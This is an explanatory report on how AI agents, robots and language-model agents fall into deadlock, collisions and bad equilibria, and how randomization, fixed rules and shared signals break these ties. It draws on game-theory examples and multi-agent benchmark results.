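# Deliberate randomization by AI agents to escape deadlock, escalation and other bad equilibria

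## Background: how agents get stuck and what randomizing means

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a robotaxi, a warehouse robot or a language model that operates software tools. When several agents act in the same place, what each one achieves depends on what the others do, so even competent agents can fall into a pattern that benefits none of them. One remedy is deliberate randomization, in which the designer has an agent make some of its choices at random so that the agents stop blocking, copying or punishing one another in sync.

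Such patterns already occur on public roads. In October 2026 a video showed robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla facing one another on an Austin street with parked cars along both sides, and none of them could get past. 快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites the person who filmed it as saying that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Tesla backed up and came forward again several times without clearing the way.

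This report uses terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A game consists of the agents playing it, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives for every combination of actions. An equilibrium (usually called a "Nash equilibrium" in textbooks, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad, meaning that every agent would do better under some other outcome they could reach together.

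### Two robots and two charging bays

In the simplest case, agents get stuck even though they have no conflict. In an example from *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026), two robots stand midway between two charging bays, and both can recharge only if they pick different bays. Suppose each robot gets 1 point if they separate and 0 if they don't. In this table and the later ones, robot A's payoff comes first.

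| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes left** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A goes right** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A pure strategy is a choice of one definite action. The two equilibria in pure strategies here are A going left while B goes right, and the reverse. Both robots going left is not an equilibrium, because either one would gain by switching alone. But if they run the same program with the same information and no randomness, both leave the left bay at the same moment, meet again at the right one, and turn round together.

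Language models do this too. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of one model to collect eight balls in ten steps, where a ball counted only if exactly one agent reached for it. At temperature 0, the setting at which a model always gives its most likely answer, the pair never finished, even when one copy was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". After each collision, both copies revised their choice in the same way and collided again. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), most groups of ten agents running the small model Llama 3.1 8B guessed too high, then overcorrected and guessed too low. They kept swinging between the two even though the models often correctly described the group as "oscillating" in their written reasoning.

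Stronger models are less prone to it, at least in pairs. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models by having copies of the same model play one-shot games against each other without communicating. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium payoff and −1 is the worst possible result. Games that reward choosing differently were the hardest, and several open-weight models scored below −0.5 on them because both copies made the same choice. The two frontier models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium payoff in nearly every kind of game.

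The alternative to a pure strategy is a mixed strategy, which machine-learning researchers call a stochastic policy. It is a rule that picks among actions with stated probabilities. Suppose both robots go left with probability *p*. They collide with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 1 if both follow the same pure strategy and falls to a minimum of one half at *p* = 0.5. Sudhakara and Nayyar (2023), in *Optimal Symmetric Strategies in Multi-Agent Systems with Decentralized Information*, use this calculation to show that identical agents can need randomness even when they all want the same thing. If the designer could program each robot differently, pure strategies would be enough, since "A left, B right" would always succeed. Often the designer can't do this, or would rather not. A self-driving car company will want the same control software in every car, and in a population that keeps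 changing, an agent may not know whether it is number one or number two.

Two agents that each toss a fair coin can be in equilibrium even though they coordinate only half the time, which is a poor result. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two taxis and two groups of passengers. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both drive to the same one. If each taxi chooses by tossing a fair coin, the team earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve this by changing its own choice, because the other will still pick the same group half the time. Both would be better off if they split the groups between them.

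### Chicken

When the players' interests also conflict, the same structure becomes Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is far worse than swerving. The payoffs are those in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

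Again there are two equilibria in pure strategies. In each, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose B swerves with probability *p*. If A swerves, A expects −(1 − *p*), because A loses 1 when B goes straight. If A goes straight, A expects *p* − 10(1 − *p*). A is willing to randomize only when these are equal, which means 9(1 − *p*) = *p*, and so *p* = 0.9. The table is symmetric, so A also swerves with probability 0.9.

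Each driver therefore swerves nine times in ten. Both swerve in 81% of encounters, exactly one does in 18%, and they crash in 1%. Each driver's average payoff is −0.1. Two drivers who took turns swerving would each alternate between 1 and −1, average 0, and never crash. The mixed equilibrium's average stays below 0 however bad a crash is. If a crash gives each driver −*c*, where *c* is greater than 1, each swerves with probability 1 − 1/*c* and averages −1/*c*.

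The mixed equilibrium in this game is itself bad, so playing it is not a good way to get unstuck. It also gives neither driver a positive reason to randomize, since both actions have the same expected payoff. A's probabilities matter only because they keep B indifferent.

Whether the mixed equilibrium is better than taking turns depends on the payoffs. The game theorist Robert Aumann gives a version of Chicken in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). If both agents yield, they get 6 each. If one dares and the other yields, the one who dares gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both dare, they get 0. In this game, the mixed equilibrium gives each agent 4⅔ on average, while strictly taking turns gives each 4½. Both agents would do much better if they always yielded, but that isn't stable because either could then get 7 by daring.

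### The prisoner's dilemma

In the two games so far, agents fail partly because they can't settle who does what. The prisoner's dilemma has no such ambiguity. These payoffs are also Aumann's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other does. It gets 6 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, and it is a bad one because both agents would prefer the 2 they would each get from mutual cooperation. Randomizing between the two actions doesn't help in a single encounter, because any probability that an agent puts on cooperating lowers its own payoff.

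When the game is repeated, it can turn into an escalation trap, a sequence in which each agent's best reply to the last hostile move is another hostile move, and everyone's losses grow. One defection, perhaps made in error, prompts a defection in reply, which prompts the next. With these payoffs, each agent loses a point per round compared with steady cooperation. Real feuds can be worse, because each move may be harsher than the one before.

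### Equilibria and failures to coordinate

A group that has settled on mutual defection looks much like a pair of robots moving back and forth between charging bays, because in both cases the agents keep acting and nothing improves. To tell the two apart, it helps to check whether one agent would gain by changing its behaviour alone.

An agent at the charging bays would gain by acting differently, and so would an agent in a deadlock, a state in which every agent waits for another and none can proceed. In the textbook example, diners sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each diner needs two forks to eat. If every diner picks up one fork and holds on to it, nobody eats. A diner who put the fork down would let a neighbour finish, and could then eat too. *DPBench* (2026) sets this problem to language models. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a minimal prompt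 and no way to communicate, deadlocked in every run. A little randomness can be enough to end a deadlock, because the first agent to act differently frees the others and none has a reason to go back.

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither agent gains by switching from defection to cooperation alone. An agent that cooperates at random lowers its own payoff, and both agents return to defecting unless the other changes its next move in response. Random cooperation can therefore help only when the agents meet repeatedly and the other agent responds to it. Anyone deciding whether to add randomness to a stuck system should first find out why it is stuck.

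### Private draws and shared draws

The methods so far use private draws, meaning that each agent generates its random numbers independently of the others. Their main advantage is that they need no communication, but they quickly become less effective as the group grows. Yuan and colleagues prove that when *N* agents each pick one of *K* targets using the same probabilities, the chance that all picks differ is at most (1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*)…(1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*). This bound is one half for two agents and two targets, and under 4% per attempt for five agents and five targets.

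Randomizing is sometimes not worthwhile. Emmons and colleagues imagine ten robots that earn 1 if all take action *a*, slightly more than 1 if exactly one takes *b* and the other nine take *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot randomizes independently, they achieve the one-and-nine split at most 39% of the time, so identical robots do best if they all take *a*.

A shared draw is a random signal that all the agents see and condition their actions on. A traffic light is a familiar example. In the crossroads game from computer scientist Aaron Roth's *NETS 412* (2017), a driver who waits gets 0, a driver who goes alone gets 1, and both get −100 if they crash. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver waits with probability 100/101. Both wait about 98% of the time, they still crash about once in ten thousand encounters, and the average payoff is zero. A light that gives each road green half the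 time gives each driver an average payoff of 0.5 with no crashes. Independent coin tosses cannot reproduce this. If each driver used a private toss to decide whether to go, both would go in a quarter of encounters.

Drivers also have a reason to obey the light. A driver who sees red would crash by going, because the other driver has a green light and is going, and a driver who sees green would waste a turn by waiting, because the other is stopping. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a random device recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by departing from its recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. An ordinary equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

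The recommendations can also give agents a higher average payoff than taking turns. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, restate Aumann's original device, which also applies to the version of Chicken where mutual yielding gives each agent 6. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both yield, only A dares, only B dares) and tells each agent only its own part. An agent told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or to dare. Yielding then earns (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and daring earns (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so the agent complies. Each agent averages 5, more than under the mixed equilibrium or strict alternation. In the laboratory experiments that Forges and Ray review, the vast majority of subjects followed a mediator's recommendations.

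A shared draw has two limits that matter for AI agents. First, it does not by itself separate identical agents. If both robots see "heads" and run the same program, both go left. The agents need either different messages, as when a traffic light shows different colours to different roads, or some existing difference, such as a direction or an ID number, that lets them respond differently to the same signal. Second, a shared draw cannot make agents act against their own interest. In Aumann's prisoner's dilemma, a coin that decided each time which agent defects and which cooperates would give both an average of 3, better than mutual cooperation. But the agent told to cooperate would get 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting, so it would defect.

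### What chance is for

Designers use randomness for several purposes. It separates agents that are alike in every respect, which no deterministic program can do. It spreads demand, so that a thousand agents that want the same server don't all call it in the same second. It can interrupt retaliation if an agent occasionally answers a hostile move with a friendly one. It can make a threat believable, because an agent might plausibly take a small risk of a disaster that it would never cause for certain. It also lets agents discover better arrangements through exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently look best in order to learn their value.

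Game theory is best known for another use of randomness, which is to hide a player's next move from an opponent. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so each can exploit any pattern in the other's choices. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, argued that chance has a different role once the players share some interests, because a player then often cares more that the other side predicts its behaviour correctly. Schelling's examples include lotteries for dividing something indivisible, such as a draft that picks a few people for long service instead of everyone for short service, and threats made smaller by attaching a stated probability that they will be carried out.

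The difference affects what an agent may reveal. A player of matching pennies must keep the result of its coin toss secret until it moves. A robot at the charging bays loses nothing by announcing that its coin came up left, and if the other robot hears this before choosing, both charge.

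## Deciding whether to use chance or a fixed rule

A fixed rule is a deterministic convention, such as a set order or a rota, that specifies what each agent does. It usually works better than chance when agents have the means to follow it, so a designer should look for a workable rule before adding randomness. The designer should first read the action logs to see how the agents are stuck, then determine whether the task needs them to act differently or alike, and finally look for something to build a rule on, such as ID numbers, a message channel or a signal that all the agents see.

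### Reading the logs

Colliding agents choose the same thing in the same step, fail, and then switch together. Waiting agents leave long runs of idle steps in the log, often while holding something another agent needs. In a retaliation, each hostile move closely follows one from the other side. A poor habit is the hardest to spot because the agents' choices remain compatible and nothing fails. The loss shows up only when somebody compares the result with that of another arrangement.

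A success rate alone can hide these differences. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *DPBench* tests five copies of a language model on the dining philosophers problem. At each step, every copy sees the state of its two forks, and all five simultaneously choose to take the left one, take the right one, put down what they hold, or wait. If two copies reach for the same fork, the simulator gives it to the lower-numbered one. After a copy eats, both its forks go back on the table. Runs last up to 30 steps, and a run counts as a deadlock if at any point the copies hold all five forks and none has two.

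The default prompt tells the models to avoid deadlock, maximize meals and share them fairly, but gives no method. The results without messages were as follows.

| Agent | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0.146 |
| Random play | 13.3% | 0.303 |

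The random player, which picks any legal action with equal probability, deadlocked less often than all five models. Each agent had only 20 or 30 runs, so the random player's lead over GPT-5.2 could be luck. Three of the models also served about 50% more meals than the random player, despite deadlocking more often. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then had the diners act one at a time, so each could see what the previous one had done. GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random player never deadlocked, but Grok did in 25% of runs and Claude in 60%. According to the logs, the problem was different from the usual one. In the stalled runs, Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini. Its diners alternated between waiting and reaching for forks they couldn't have, and nobody put a fork down. Randomizing which fork to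 reach for first would do little to fix this, but a rule that made a diner release its fork after a few steps without progress would address it directly.

The 60% deadlock rate should be read with caution. It consists of runs that reached the time limit, which the benchmark counts as deadlocks if any diner hasn't eaten enough. But Gemini served fewer meals per step than Claude here (0.057 against 0.078), or fewer than two meals for five diners in a 30-step run. By the stated rule, most of Gemini's runs should have counted as deadlocks too. Anyone using a deadlock rate to choose between remedies should also look at how much work was done.

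### Whether the agents should differ or match

Random choice helps agents that need to pick different targets and harms agents that need to pick the same one. Yuan and colleagues built a test, DivvyBench, that contains both situations. Its Competitive setting uses the rules of the ball-collecting task in which copies labeled "Leader" and "Follower" kept colliding. The Cooperative setting has the same eight targets and ten steps, but a target counts only if both agents pick it in the same step. A Mixed setting has targets of both kinds. In every setting, the agents choose at the same time without exchanging messages. The targets are colored balls on a table, areas to survey from the air, or places to search in a house.

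Yuan and colleagues give a bound for agents that draw independently from the same probabilities. In the Competitive setting, it means that two such agents pick different targets at most 7/8 of the time when eight targets are left. If they succeed, six remain and the bound falls to 5/6, then to 3/4 with four left and 1/2 with two left. The chance of finishing in the minimum four steps is therefore at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27.

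That figure understates how well independent draws work, because the agents have ten steps and can still finish after six collisions. If both agents use ordinary random number generators to pick evenly among the remaining targets, and try again after every collision, the same probabilities give them a 98% chance of finishing in time. The six existing prompting methods that Yuan and colleagues tried succeeded between 41% and 73% of the time, running the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature lets a model's answers vary, but it doesn't make the model choose evenly, so two copies that both favor the most obvious ball will keep colliding over it.

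In the Cooperative setting, the same even random choice would almost always fail. Two agents choosing among eight targets match one time in eight, and they need eight matches in ten steps, so they would finish about once in 1,800 attempts. The models' similarity is an advantage here. Agents using ReAct, a standard prompt that has the model reason briefly before acting, finished 97% of Cooperative episodes because both copies usually went for the same target. Raising the temperature made agents worse at this.

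Yuan and colleagues also reversed the list of targets shown to one of the two agents. ReAct's success rate rose from 41% to 95% in the Competitive setting, but fell from 97% to zero in the Cooperative setting and from 57% to 5% in the Mixed setting. Giving each agent its own ordering is thus an easy way to spread agents out, as long as nothing in the task requires them to meet. Tasks like the Mixed one need a separate decision for each target, so setting one level of randomness for the whole system isn't enough.

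### Finding something to build a rule on

The Leader and Follower labels failed by themselves because neither agent had been told which balls the Leader should take. To remedy this, Yuan and colleagues propose Theory of Scene, a prompt that has each agent derive a division of labor from what all of them can see. The agent first works out whether the scene and the roles already divide the work. It then determines whether each target requires several agents at once, only one agent, or a sequence of stages. Finally, it plans for the whole team and carries out its own role's part. For example, two agents might both put the ball colors in alphabetical order, with the Leader working from one end and the Follower from the other. If the balls need both agents, they start together at the top of the list.

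With this prompt, the agents finished 99.3% of Competitive episodes, all the Cooperative ones and 99.3% of the Mixed ones. The best scores among the other methods were 73%, 97% and 57% respectively, and they didn't all come from the same method. When the agents saw the targets in different orders, those using Theory of Scene also did much better than those using the other methods, finishing over 90% of Cooperative episodes and over 80% of Mixed ones.

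The prompt still depends on the agents having different labels. When Yuan and colleagues gave both agents the same description at temperature 0, success in the Competitive setting fell to 0.7%, and raising the temperature to 1.0 increased it only to 11%. Calling the agents "A0" and "A1" gave 93% success, and "Leader" and "Follower" gave 100%. So agents need a difference between them and a rule for interpreting it. If they have no labels, a designer can have them draw random ranks and then follow a fixed rule based on them.

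A rule that every agent works out for itself can also fail for all of them at once. In GovSim, a simulation in which five agents harvest a stock that regrows, Theory of Scene kept the stock alive for an average of 85% of the 12 rounds, compared with 59% for the next best method. But when Yuan and colleagues extended the game, half the runs in its pasture version had collapsed by round 12. The usual cause was a single round in which the agents divided the entire stock. In every other round, they had divided only the half that would grow back. Computing each agent's share with a few lines of ordinary code would prevent that mistake.

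Leaving agents to discover a convention unaided is even riskier. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that frontier models failed even in very small coordination problems. The models had a limited understanding of what made the problems hard and reasoned poorly about their partners. Asking a model to predict its partner's behavior doesn't reliably fix this. In DivvyBench, agents that tried to predict their partners were right about 30% of the time in the Competitive setting, where they needed the prediction. They were right over 90% of the time in the Cooperative setting, but ReAct did better there without predicting.

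In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested chance, a fixed rule and communication on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst.

| What the five Gemini diners had | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 90% | 0.146 |
| Random timing | 0% | 0.275 |
| Fixed grab order | 0% | 0.733 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |

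Under the fixed order, even-numbered diners had to take the right fork first and odd-numbered diners the left. Because the diners don't all start on the same side, they can't end up in a circle where each waits for the next. They ate more than two and a half times as much under this order as with random timing, and the rule required no extra model calls.

The random-timing figure is weaker evidence against chance than it looks. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the low number of meals to an "asymmetric rule" that left philosopher 0 with fewer. But the prompt in their appendix contains no such rule and gives all five diners the same advice, which is to sometimes wait a turn or two instead of grabbing at once, and to act after a long wait. Their explanation would fit a different textbook remedy, which the paper's introduction also calls symmetry breaking, where one diner picks up the forks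 in reverse order. A simpler explanation is that diners can't eat while they wait.

The prompt also doesn't specify a probability of waiting or provide a random number generator, and language models often sample poorly when asked to randomize by themselves. Throughput with this prompt was about the same as with random play, given the margins of error. The experiment therefore shows that a vague instruction to vary one's timing can prevent deadlock but greatly reduce the number of meals eaten. It doesn't show how well a tuned random delay would work.

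The fixed order had a drawback of its own. On the benchmark's fairness scale, where 1 means that everyone ate equally, it scored 0.409, the lowest of all the Gemini conditions, against 0.512 for random timing and 0.692 for three message rounds. The likely reason is the tie-breaking. Under a fixed order, the same neighbors keep reaching for the same fork, and the lower-numbered one wins each time. Renumbering the diners every so often should spread the advantage around. (A prompt with no stated goal scored a perfect 1 for fairness, because nobody ate at all.)

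A single round of messages had almost no effect. All five diners announced their plans at the same time, so their plans could conflict, with no chance to change them. Three rounds let the diners react to one another, although they did what they had announced only 76% of the time, and took four to five times as many model calls. Without several message rounds, letting the diners remember the last few steps made no detectable difference.

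Each of these remedies ran only 20 times, except the single message round, which ran 30. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is consistent with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. The ranking by meals is clearer, and it favors a fixed order wherever the agents are numbered and someone can write the order down.

### When one agent has to act

Sometimes only one agent needs to do a task, such as restarting a failed server, and each would prefer that another did it. Diekmann (1985) introduced the standard model of this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. In the model, each of *N* agents gains *U* if at least one acts, and any agent that acts loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*. The agents choose at the same time.

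An agent that acts gets *U* − *K* for certain. An agent that holds back gets *U* unless all the others hold back too. If each of the others acts with probability *p*, they all hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). The agent is indifferent between acting and holding back when this probability equals *K*/*U*. According to *Let George Do It*, a later paper on the same game, there is only one equilibrium in which every agent uses the same strategy. In that equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

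If the cost of acting is a fifth of the benefit, two agents each act 80% of the time, and the job goes undone 4% of the time. With ten agents, each acts only about 16% of the time, and the job goes undone about 17% of the time, roughly four times as often. Diekmann also pointed out that each agent averages only *U* − *K* in this equilibrium, which is what it would get by doing the job every time.

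A designer who controls all ten agents doesn't have to use those probabilities, which follow from each agent counting only its own gain. The designer can count everyone's. If *U* is 1, the ten agents earn 8 in total at the equilibrium. If they all act with the same probability, the highest total is about 9.2, reached when each acts 35% of the time. The job then goes undone in about 1.3% of cases, but three or four agents do it on average. If the designer names one agent to act, the job always gets done exactly once and the total is 9.8. This arrangement is also stable, because the named agent knows nobody else will act and so still gains by acting.

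The result for large groups depends on how the burden of volunteering changes with the number of volunteers. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) analyzes a version in which the burden falls steeply as more agents volunteer. If it is small enough to start with, adding agents can make the job more likely to get done. That could apply to agents that split a large search between them, but not to ten agents that each run the same full test.

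An experiment with software teams also supports naming someone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favor safety.

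Programs written by teams caught fewer cases than those a single agent wrote. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work. A group chat helped only in part. When Srinivasan and colleagues pooled the models, making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 points over the ordinary team, compared with 24 points for a single agent. The safety lead alone had uneven results on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Adding a written safety specification worked more reliably across models and brought the gain to 32 points.

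Whether anybody tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams. These behaviors explained less in a second task, a news recommender, where the gaps were smaller.

The experiment doesn't test Diekmann's game, because the coders shared a goal and had no obvious personal reason to leave the work to others. They seem to have neglected the whole system because their instructions covered only one part of it. Random volunteering wasn't among the remedies, but it would still leave no coder assigned to check the whole program. When a job matters and the agents have names, a designer should assign it to one of them. If the work should rotate, a shared draw can decide which agent does it.

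### Randomizing first and then keeping the result

Agents that start with no labels or messages can still base a rule on their first lucky success if they meet repeatedly and can see what happened last time. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies repeated coordination games between players who want the same outcome but don't know which of several equally good ways to reach it their partner will choose. In some of its examples, players randomize until they happen to coordinate, then repeat what worked. They use the precedent as a focal point, meaning an option that stands out enough for each to expect the other to choose it.

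For example, if the two robots at the charging bays each toss their own fair coin every round, they choose different bays half the time and earn 5 points on average over ten rounds. Suppose instead that they toss only until they first choose different bays, then follow a fixed rule that each returns to the bay it used before. They fail once on average before they separate, so they earn about 9 points.

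After their first success, both robots have to follow the same convention. They can each return to the same bay or swap bays every time, and both conventions work equally well. If one robot stays and the other swaps, they collide again. *Breaking the Symmetry* (Bhaskar, 1997) analyzes this problem for games in which identical players need different roles. When the players' interests coincide exactly, there may be several equally good conventions and no way to choose between them, so the players again have trouble coordinating, this time on a convention. A slight conflict of interest often leaves a single best convention. For AI agents that share a program, the simplest solution is to write the convention into the code along with the coin toss.

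Keeping a successful arrangement is harder when agents can't tell whether they have one. A software agent may find a file locked because another agent chose it, or because of an unrelated fault. Ballard and Boosey's *Dynamic coordination with switching costs* models two players who look for compatible platforms when outcomes are noisy and switching is costly. The players stay put while they are confident enough that they already match. Otherwise they randomize, and they are more likely to switch when they are more pessimistic, when the switching cost is lower, or when matched players are more likely to succeed. In practice, an agent should start randomizing again after a run of failures, but not after a single failure if failures are common anyway.

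People don't always find the strategy "toss until it works, then repeat" by themselves. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence that human players learned optimally when the task was mentally undemanding and gave them little information. Complexity and irrelevant details interfered with learning, even when only one strategy was best. Language-model agents usually work with long contexts full of irrelevant details, which is a reason to build the strategy into the surrounding software instead of relying on the models to work it out.

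### Matching the trap to a remedy

The table below lists what to look for in the logs, the first remedy to try and the role chance can play. Several traps can occur in the same system, and a designer may need to treat each separately.

| What the logs show | First remedy to try | Where chance fits |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pick the same target and collide | Number the agents and assign targets by number | Without numbers, each agent picks at random until they separate, then keeps its target |
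| Agents pick different targets when they need to meet | Give all agents the same ordered list or a shared signal | A shared draw can pick the meeting point; private draws make things worse |
| Each agent holds a resource and waits for another | Set a fixed order for taking resources, or allow several rounds of messages | Random delays help if the agents have no usable order, but they cost throughput |
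| Every agent leaves a job to the others | Name one agent and give it authority to act | A shared draw can choose the agent; private draws leave some chance that nobody acts |
| Many agents request one resource at the same moment | Use a queue or a schedule | Random delays spread the requests if no central scheduler exists |
| Two rivals each refuse to give way | Use a shared signal or have them take turns | A shared draw can decide who yields; a risky threat may win the point but can end in disaster |
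| Each hostile move brings another in reply | Find out whether the first move was an error, and agree on a truce if the rivals can communicate | Random forgiveness, as in generous tit-for-tat, which usually copies the other side's last move but sometimes lets a hostile one pass |
| Agents repeat a stable but poor arrangement | If someone knows a better arrangement, switch all the agents together | If nobody does, exploration can find one |

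## Breaking ties between identical agents

When agents have no ID numbers, labels or other differences for a fixed rule to use, they have to create a difference themselves, and they can't be sure of doing so without random numbers.

### Why identical agents stay identical

The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved this in 1980 for networks of identical processors that have to choose a leader. *Leader Election*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives a short version of the argument. The processors are arranged in a ring, run the same deterministic program and work in rounds.

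1. All the processors start in the same state.
2. Because their states match, they all send the same messages.
3. Because the ring looks the same from every position, they all receive the same messages.
4. Each runs the same program on the same state and the same messages, so all of them end the round in the same new state.
5. The next round therefore begins with matching states too, and so does every round after it.

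If one processor ever marks itself as the leader, all the others mark themselves as the leader in the same round. This is true whatever the program computes, so more rounds, more messages or a cleverer program won't help.

Angluin's own proof needs even less symmetry. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, describe it as using a ring of four processors, each always in the same state as the one opposite. If one decides it is the leader, the opposite one does too, so the program either elects two leaders or never finishes.

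Without a common clock, the program still isn't guaranteed to break the tie. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* gives a similar proof for messages with unpredictable delays, showing that the network can keep returning to a state in which all the processors match. Small timing differences may well separate real agents, but a designer can't count on them.

The argument fails if anything distinguishes the agents. In a star-shaped network, for example, the central processor can become the leader because it has more neighbors than the rest. Leshno and Sudan (2013), in *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination*, reach a similar conclusion about two players who must learn to interpret each other's messages. No deterministic method guarantees that they will coordinate unless they differ at the start, but randomization can supply the difference.

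Random numbers invalidate step 4 of the argument. If each processor has its own random number generator, two processors can be in the same state, receive the same messages and still act differently. The draws must be independent, because identical processors that start their generators from the same seed get the same numbers and keep acting the same way.

### How many attempts it takes

Two agents that toss fair coins until the results differ, like the robots at the charging bays, need two rounds on average. The chance that they are still stuck after *k* rounds is 1/2^*k*, about one in a thousand after ten rounds and one in a million after twenty.

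Larger groups do much worse, as the bound from Yuan and colleagues implies. If each of three agents picks one of three actions at random, with equal probability, all three picks differ in 6 of the 27 possible combinations, or 22%, so the agents need 4.5 attempts on average. If they can see one another's choices, an agent that was alone in its choice can keep it while the others draw again from the actions still open. This lowers the average to about 2.6 attempts.

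If the agents can send messages, they have a better method. Each draws a random number and announces it to the group, and a fixed rule turns the numbers into roles. The highest number takes the first action, the next highest takes the second, and so on. This fails only if two agents draw the same number. If each of *n* agents draws *k* random bits, the chance that all the numbers differ is

(1 − 1/2^*k*) × (1 − 2/2^*k*) × … × (1 − (*n* − 1)/2^*k*).

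Five agents with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255, get 255/256 × 254/256 × 253/256 × 252/256, or about 96%.

| Agents | All choose different actions in one attempt | Average attempts needed | All draw different 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 99.6% |
| 3 | 22% | 4.5 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 26 | 96.1% |
| 10 | 0.036% | 2,756 | 83.7% |

If *n* agents each draw a random *k*-bit number, the chance of a tie is roughly *n*(*n* − 1)/2^(*k* + 1) as long as ties are rare, so each extra bit halves it. Twenty agents drawing 8-bit numbers would tie more often than not, while a thousand agents drawing 32-bit numbers would tie about once in 8,600 draws. Longer numbers add almost no overhead, so there is little reason to use short ones.

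*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) presents a proof that no method does better than this one. When identical agents broadcast *k* bits each, the chance that they all choose different actions is at most the chance that their bit strings all differ. The proof assumes that agents with the same string always choose the same action, but two tied agents could each toss one more coin and choose different actions half the time without sending another message. The formula therefore gives the exact chance of a strict order but slightly underestimates the chance of success.

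Patil and colleagues trace the idea to *On Learning to Coordinate* (Case, Jain and colleagues, 2003), which shows that a small, bounded number of random bits makes algorithms better at learning to coordinate than any deterministic algorithm can be. Patil and colleagues cite this as proof that agents without IDs need shared random bits, but the result is narrower than that. The claim that agents without IDs need randomness rests on Angluin's argument.

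A shared random draw can replace the announcements only if the agents already differ. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) describes agents that all see the same random signal and always choose different actions without exchanging messages, because each uses its own function to turn the signal into an action.

### Electing a leader

Often the group needs to choose only one agent as leader. The leader can then number the others, and from then on the agents can follow a fixed rule. Choosing one leader is also much quicker than waiting for every agent to make a different choice.

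Itai and Rodeh's simplest algorithm works on a ring of *n* identical processors that share a clock and know *n*. All the processors start out active. In each phase, each of the *a* active processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. Each candidate sends a marker around the ring, and every processor counts the markers to find the number of candidates. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next phase. If there are none, the same processors try again.

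With *a* processors, the chance of exactly one candidate is (1 − 1/*a*)^(*a* − 1), which is 50% for two processors, 39% for ten, and never less than about 37% for a ring of any size. The average number of phases levels off at about 2.44 as the ring grows. Ten agents would need thousands of attempts to choose ten different actions independently, but only two or three phases to choose a leader.

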